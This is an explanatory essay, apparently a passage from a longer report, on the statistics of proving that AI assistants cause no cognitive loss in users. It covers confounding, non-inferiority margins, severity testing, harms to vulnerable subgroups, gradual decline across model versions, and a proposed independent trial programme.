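Researchers can't adjust for something they haven't measured, but they can calculate how strong its effect would have to be to change their conclusion. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. An unmeasured trait that mattered as much as age could explain the whole six-point fall only if the share of patients with that trait had changed by 29 percentage points. A single trait is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months. Several smaller changes could together have caused the fall, especially if the doctors were also hurrying.

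A common calculation for ratios is the E-value, where R is the ratio of risks, inverted if it is below 1:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Benge and Scullin found a 26% lower rate of decline, a ratio of 0.74, so R is 1/0.74, or 1.35, and E is about 2.0. A hidden trait could therefore explain the result if it made people about twice as likely not to use technology and about twice as likely to decline. Early-stage dementia could plausibly do both.

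Claims of safety are especially vulnerable to confounding because the losses that matter are small. If each extra SD of an unmeasured trait, such as curiosity, raised test scores by 0.5 SD, the trait could hide a loss of 0.1 SD if AI users had just 0.2 SD more of it than non-users, whereas hiding a loss of 0.5 SD would take a full SD more.

### Raising an alarm or supporting a claim of safety

Observational studies can give reasonable evidence against very large losses. If careful studies that adjusted for earlier scores found no gap between heavy users and others, it would be hard to maintain that assistants typically lower people's scores by half a standard deviation (SD). Researchers usually can't be confident enough about unmeasured differences between the groups to rule out a loss of 0.1 SD this way.

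An observational study that finds no harm is more convincing when its likely bias runs against the assistant. Suppose heavy users of the assistant started a programming course with lower marks than their classmates, but did equally well in a supervised final exam. Their weaker start should have made the assistant look harmful, so a large hidden loss would be unlikely. Researchers would still need to check that heavy users hadn't studied more or received extra teaching.

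Researchers could also test their observational method by running a one-year randomised trial with a few thousand people and applying the method to hundreds of thousands of others over the same year. If both gave nearly the same answer, they would have more reason to trust the observational estimates for later years, when the trial had ended. But the bias may change over time. As more people adopt AI, those who still avoid it will become a smaller and more unusual group, and comparisons with them will be less informative about everyone else.

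A critic should need much weaker evidence to ask for a trial than a developer needs to claim safety. The Polish results justify a randomised trial, even though they don't prove that AI erodes doctors' skills, because they make the effect plausible and a missed cancer is serious. The Tartu correlation would be a poor reason for one because Lepp and Kaimre's simpler explanation accounts for it. The standards should differ because a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary trial or some extra practice without AI, while false reassurance could leave millions of people using a harmful product.

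## Could any feasible study establish safety?

Some critics think no study could show that an AI assistant is safe, because every trial covers only some abilities, some users and a few months or years. Drug regulators accept a weaker claim, that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. Others would ask instead whether an assistant's benefits outweigh its losses, or which design does the least damage. These positions differ mainly over what a developer should have to prove and what everyone else should do in the meantime.

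### Doubts that no trial can remove

The most general doubt comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that no argument can justify conclusions about unobserved cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains his reasoning. Logic alone can't show that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and an argument from experience is circular because it already assumes that they do. So if 2,000 people use an assistant for a year without any cognitive decline, it doesn't follow that the next user will have none.

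Hume's argument about induction doesn't help here because it applies equally to aspirin, calculators and schools without AI, and it undermines findings of harm as well as findings of safety. The more serious doubts are specific to AI assistants. Developers replace the models that a trial tested, a loss might begin only after the trial has ended, and results from adults may not apply to children.

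Some campaigners respond with the precautionary principle, which roughly says that people should avoid a possible danger even before it has been proved. Fairplay, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, asks in *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) for a five-year halt to pupils' use of generative AI in schools. After that, a product would have to "demonstrate absolute safety" on matters such as addiction, privacy and mental health, and improve learning "without cognitive offloading".

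No product could meet these conditions, however long the pause lasted. A trial can narrow the range of possible losses but can't rule out every loss, and even a spelling checker involves some offloading. Unless somebody replaced the conditions with measurable ones, the pause would become a permanent ban. Fairplay also overstates the evidence when it says that students do worse even with tutors that withhold answers. In the Turkish experiment, students with such a tutor did about as well in the exam as those without AI. But Fairplay is right that nobody knows the long-term effects on children, and its proposals for independent audits and a register of the products schools use don't depend on proving absolute safety.

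Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk. He argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Keeping AI out of a school, for example, might deprive pupils of gains like those in the Middlebury trial. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products. His reply works only if firms can meet the burden. A regulator can reasonably require a developer to show that any loss is below 0.1 SD, but not that there is no loss.

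### Safety within a margin

Dale's *Confirming the Null* (2024) explains why a margin matters. On his account, a study confirms a hypothesis if the whole confidence interval lies inside the range of values the hypothesis allows, rejects it if the whole interval lies outside that range, and is otherwise inconclusive. The hypothesis that the assistant causes exactly no loss allows only a single value, so no amount of data could confirm it, because an interval with any width can't fit inside a point. The hypothesis that the assistant causes a loss of less than 0.1 SD allows a range of values, and a few thousand people might be enough to produce an interval that fits inside it.

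Dale also objects to comparing a statistical test to a criminal trial, with "no effect" as the presumption of innocence. A court has to reach a verdict, while researchers can say that the data don't settle the question. Textbooks sometimes make this comparison, and developers may find it attractive. But if nobody has tested an assistant properly, its safety is undecided, and a presumption of innocence is not evidence that it is safe.

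People who defend the regulators' approach add that a stricter demand would condemn every technology. Nobody ran a non-inferiority trial of the calculator or the search engine before releasing it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the workplace evidence of deskilling consists of one contested study of colonoscopy, an analogy with aviation, and some small or correlational findings, while a large body of pooled research on earlier technologies points the other way. It also cites a randomised trial in which the same kind of colonoscopy software didn't help doctors find more growths, which makes it harder to explain how they could have come to depend on it.

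This is a good reason not to demand proof of zero loss, but it doesn't show that assistants need no testing. Studies of earlier technologies may be favourable partly because healthier people are more likely to use them. Earlier tools also took over narrower tasks than assistants do, and some still weakened skills. Trattner cites research on airline cockpits in which pilots' rarely practised skills declined, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures.

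### Weighing benefits and comparing designs

A school that has already decided to buy a chatbot may only want to know which one does the least damage. Researchers can answer that without asking anyone to give up AI. Trattner proposes comparing two versions of a fact-checking tool that give the same verdict and explanation. One shows them immediately, while the other first shows the evidence and asks for the user's own judgement. Maier and colleagues similarly tested added features in their fraction assistant, and found that feedback on people's own thinking reduced how much work they handed over to it.

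But the least harmful of several designs may still be harmful, and comparing two assistants can't show whether it is. Trattner therefore adds two groups without the tool, one that practises the task and one that spends the time on something unrelated.

Weighing benefits against losses is the right way to decide whether to use an assistant, as drug regulators do. The EMA says that meeting the margin doesn't guarantee a favourable decision, because regulators also consider the other results and the quality of the trial. But weighing a loss requires knowing its size, so this approach still requires the trials.

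### Would the study have found the harm?

A result within a margin is only as convincing as the trial that produced it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data support a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. She calls that probability the severity of the test.

In the fraction trial by Maier and colleagues, people with the assistant did 0.078 SD worse, with a standard error of 0.119 SD. If the true loss were 0.3 SD, the trial would have shown a loss larger than 0.078 SD about 97% of the time, so the claim that the loss is below 0.3 SD has passed a severe test. The figure is 85% for the claim that the loss is below 0.2 SD, and 57%, little better than chance, for 0.1 SD. These figures match the probabilities that a flat prior gives, but Mayo interprets them as severity, meaning how thoroughly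 the trial has tested each claim, not how probable the claim is.

The idea is most useful for flaws that don't show up in the confidence interval. Suppose a trial has 2,100 people in each group and estimates a loss of 0.03 SD. The interval extends to 0.09 SD, so the assistant passes a margin of 0.1 SD. The last column below gives the chance that the trial would have estimated a loss larger than 0.03 SD if the assistant really caused a loss of 0.1 SD.

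| What happened | How a true loss of 0.1 SD would appear | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone followed instructions | 0.10 SD | 99% |
| Half of the control group used AI | 0.05 SD | 74% |
| 80% of the assistant group and 50% of the controls used AI | 0.03 SD | 50% |
| The loss begins only after the trial | None | 17% |

The published result would look the same in all four cases. A positive control can't help with the fourth, but it helps separate the first from the second and third, because contamination would also shrink the loss caused by an answer-giving assistant.

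Shao and colleagues give an example of how passing a test can mean little. GPT-4's predictions of human survey experiments fell convincingly within 0.20 SD of the real result in 58 of 156 comparisons, but always predicting "no effect" would have passed 42 of those 58.

Many Bayesians reject severity. They hold that evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, not on what the test might have shown instead. This dispute matters less than it seems for AI trials, because a Bayesian who allowed for contamination would also conclude that a contaminated trial provides little evidence. Mayo's warning about comparing only two hypotheses is still useful. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white", but it hardly shows that 90% is right. Likewise, overwhelming evidence for "no loss" over "a loss of 0.2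 SD" doesn't rule out a loss of 0.05 SD.

### When one user in ten is badly harmed

Suppose 10% of an assistant's users lose 0.5 SD and the rest lose nothing. If the loss affected general ability, each person in that 10% would lose 7.5 IQ points. The average loss across all users is 0.05 SD, so the assistant would have a 90% chance of passing a trial with 8,400 people in each group and a margin of 0.1 SD, even though a million people would be badly harmed if it had ten million users.

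Effects probably vary between users. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports no reliable average difference, in rounds played without AI, between people who had AI earlier and people who never had it. But those who had explained their reasoning on at least 40% of their turns with the AI did 0.59 SD better than people who never had it. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had asked for AI help later got 3.42 items right per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, so the AI may not have caused these differences.

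If researchers can identify the vulnerable group in advance, they can set a separate limit on acceptable loss for it. If that group is a tenth of a trial with 2,100 people per arm, it has 210 people in each arm. The trial would almost certainly detect a loss of 0.5 SD among them, but the smallest limit it could reliably meet for them would be about 0.32 SD. Meeting a limit of 0.2 SD would require recruiting more people from that group.

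People who ask an assistant for complete answers are the obvious group to worry about, but researchers normally identify them only after the trial has started. Researchers could instead give every participant an assistant for a week before random assignment and record what they ask for. They could then compare the answer-seekers in the assistant group with those in the control group, and randomisation would make the comparison fair.

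Harm to a vulnerable group is much harder to detect if nobody knows who is vulnerable. Looking for a surplus of very low scores hardly helps. In this example, 11.2% of users would score as low as the bottom tenth of the control group, compared with 10.9% if every user had lost 0.05 SD instead.

A better method is to measure how much each person's score changes. If a few people lose a lot and the others lose nothing, changes will be more spread out in the assistant group than in the control group. With one test before the trial and one after, and a correlation of 0.7 between them, researchers would need about 22,500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the extra spread. If they averaged several tests before and several after, and this raised the correlation to 0.9, they would need about 3,400 in each group. They would then have to check whether the extra spread came from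 users who lost or gained.

If one user in a thousand lost one SD of cognitive ability, the average loss would be 0.001 SD, which no feasible trial could detect.

### Five versions, each slightly worse than the last

If a developer ran a trial of each new version against the previous one with a margin of 0.1 SD, five new versions could all pass despite a total loss of 0.5 SD. Schumi and Wittes describe the same problem in medicine, where it is called "biocreep". Drug B passes against drug A, drug C passes against drug B, and drug C may be no better than a placebo.

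A full 0.5 SD decline is extremely unlikely, because a version exactly 0.1 SD worse than its predecessor passes only one time in 40. Smaller declines are a greater risk. If each version is 0.05 SD worse and each trial has 8,400 people in each group, each version has a 90% chance of passing, and the chance that all five pass is 59%. Users would then be 0.25 SD worse off, two and a half times the margin, even though every report had described the new version as no worse than the old one. A developer that tested several candidates and released whichever passed would have an even higher chance of passing.

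The solution is to apply the margin to the total loss compared with people who use no AI. A developer doesn't need a new group without AI for every version, because it can keep an exact copy of the version that went through the first trial. Suppose that trial estimated a loss of 0.02 SD, with a standard error of 0.015, and that a later trial finds the fifth version 0.03 SD worse than the saved copy, with a standard error of 0.02. The calculation is:

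total loss = 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 SD

standard error = √(0.015² + 0.02²) = 0.025 SD

upper limit = 0.05 + 1.96 × 0.025 ≈ 0.099 SD

The fifth version narrowly passes. If it had been 0.04 SD worse than the saved copy, the upper limit would have been 0.109 SD and it would have failed. The method assumes that the saved copy still affects people as it did in the first trial. This may change as people learn to use assistants differently, so researchers would need a new group without AI every few years.

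Developers can't assume that a minor update is harmless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three openly available models scored machine-learning research proposals. One model's new version was about 0.3 SD more lenient. Another model, Mistral Small, gave 93% of the proposals the same score after an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, though it could still tell good code from bad. Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 requests before replacing a model.

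A developer could run a similar check on an assistant by sending the same few hundred user requests, covering each main kind of use, to the old and new versions. It would record how often each version gave a complete answer to someone who had only asked for help. This would show which updates most need a trial, though it wouldn't measure any effect on people.

### A new model, a child and a heavy user

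Random assignment shows an assistant's effect on the people who enrolled. Trattner notes that extending the result to another population requires further assumptions, some of which researchers can make explicit. Suppose answer-seekers lose 0.2 SD and everyone else loses nothing. If 30% of the people in the trial are answer-seekers, the average loss is 0.06 SD. In a school where 70% of pupils are answer-seekers, it would be 0.14 SD, which is over the margin. This holds only if answer-seekers in the school lose as much as those in the trial.

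Knowing what causes cognitive loss would help most in judging a new model. If researchers randomised how readily an assistant gave complete answers, and the loss rose and fell with that, a new model that gave them as readily would probably have a similar effect. But a more capable model can do tasks its predecessor couldn't, so people may hand over more of their work even if the model responds to each request in the same way.

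Evidence that moderate use is safe does not establish that heavy use is safe. If people in a trial use the assistant for an hour a day and the result rules out a loss of 0.1 SD or more, someone who uses it for three hours could still lose up to 0.3 SD, assuming that losses grow in proportion to use. Researchers could randomly limit some people to half an hour a day and others to three hours, but the results would provide little evidence about anyone who used it for longer.

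Safety is hardest to establish for children. *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that adults who rely on AI hand over skills they already have, whereas children may never develop them. Its evidence that AI causes this is thin, relying partly on a correlation and on brain recordings made while people wrote essays, but the distinction is still a good reason not to apply adult results to children. Children need their own trial, because nobody in an adult trial is learning to write or reason for the first time, and no adjustment to the results can make up for that. Brookings also distinguishes a teacher's use of AI for a specific purpose in a lesson from open-ended use of a general chatbot, so a classroom trial wouldn't show whether a chatbot is safe for the same pupils at home.

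### A feasible body of evidence

No single study could close all of these gaps, but a programme with six parts could close many of them.

1. **A large trial in adults.** Researchers would randomly assign people to use no AI, the assistant under test, or a positive control that displays complete answers. The trial would last a year, with about 2,200 people in each group and a margin of 0.1 SD on each of five abilities. An independent panel would choose the margin and the abilities in advance.
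2. **A period without AI.** Everyone would take the tests when the assistant was withdrawn and again after four weeks without any AI. The assistant would have to pass both times.
3. **Limits for subgroups.** The loss would also have to be below 0.2 SD in each group that the panel had named as vulnerable, such as answer-seekers, older adults and people with low initial scores. Researchers would recruit extra people from these groups and check whether the assistant had made changes in scores more spread out.
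4. **Smaller trials for new versions.** Each update would go through the check of standard requests. If its behaviour had changed noticeably, researchers would compare it with the saved copy and add the difference to the total loss.
5. **Long-term monitoring.** Researchers would test the participants every year after the trial, along with a larger sample of ordinary users.
6. **Independent conduct.** Universities or a public body would run the tests, hold the data and publish the results, whatever they showed.

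The monitoring would need statistical methods designed for repeated checks. Patra and Jha simulated studies of a treatment with no effect in which researchers looked at the data 100 times and stopped at the first significant result. This produced false alarms in 37.6% of the studies, compared with 2.2% with a method built for continuous checking. Monitoring could justify a new trial or a warning, but it couldn't extend the claim of safety to ten years, because by then there would be no comparable group without AI.

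The weakest part of the plan is the control group. People who rely on AI most would be the least willing to give it up for a year, so the trial would under-represent them. Participants would also have to keep using an increasingly outdated version, and some would switch to a competitor. The researchers would need logs, device checks and payments for compliance, and would have to report how much non-compliance remained. Using the positive control for a year also raises an ethical problem, although it is easier to justify for adults who already use chatbots this way and know the trial's purpose.

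### What the evidence would allow someone to say

Patra and Jha propose a "licensing rule", under which a result supports a claim only if the claim matches both the way the study was run and what the statistical method guarantees. If the assistant passed every part of the trial, the rule would allow this sentence:

> Among adults who volunteered for the trial and used version X of this assistant for about an hour a day for a year, average scores on tests of five named abilities, taken without AI, were less than 0.1 SD below what they would have been if these adults had not used AI. This held both immediately and four weeks after they stopped. In each named subgroup, the difference was less than 0.2 SD.

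A report should add that if an assistant broke any of these limits, a trial run as planned would pass it at most one time in 40, and that this trial detected the loss caused by the positive control. The result would not cover children, people who use the assistant all day, later versions or the second year. The evidence would not support the phrase "shown to be safe for your mind", which leaves out all of those limits.

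A narrow conclusion like this would still be useful. Liu and colleagues found losses of 0.2 SD or more after ten minutes with an assistant, and this conclusion would rule out losses that large from ordinary adult use over a much longer period. Employers could use it to choose between products. A developer whose assistant failed the test would learn which ability had suffered.

### Who could run it

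A developer could carry out much of the work. OpenAI and Bocconi University have already run a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 students. Only a developer can preserve an old version of its assistant and supply complete logs. But a developer that chose the tests, held the data and announced the result would have many chances to make its product look harmless. The developer should provide the assistant, the logs and the money, and have no veto over the results.

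Public research bodies have more experience following large numbers of people for years. In the United States, a group that includes several of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which tracks more than 10,000 adolescents. The NIH Toolbox, a standard set of tests, covers ages 7 and over, and a companion version covers ages 3 to 6. Brookings suggests that Congress ask for a study of whether existing tests and programmes could detect stunted development. Its model is the height and weight charts that American paediatricians have used since 1977 to spot children who aren't growing as expected.

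The main obstacle is probably a lack of incentive rather than a lack of money or expertise. Drug companies ran large heart trials of diabetes drugs because the FDA made the trials a condition of sale. An AI developer can sell its assistant without such a trial, and risks an embarrassing result if it runs one. Legislators could require the evidence, but school systems and large employers could act sooner by refusing to buy an assistant whose developer hadn't paid for an independent trial.
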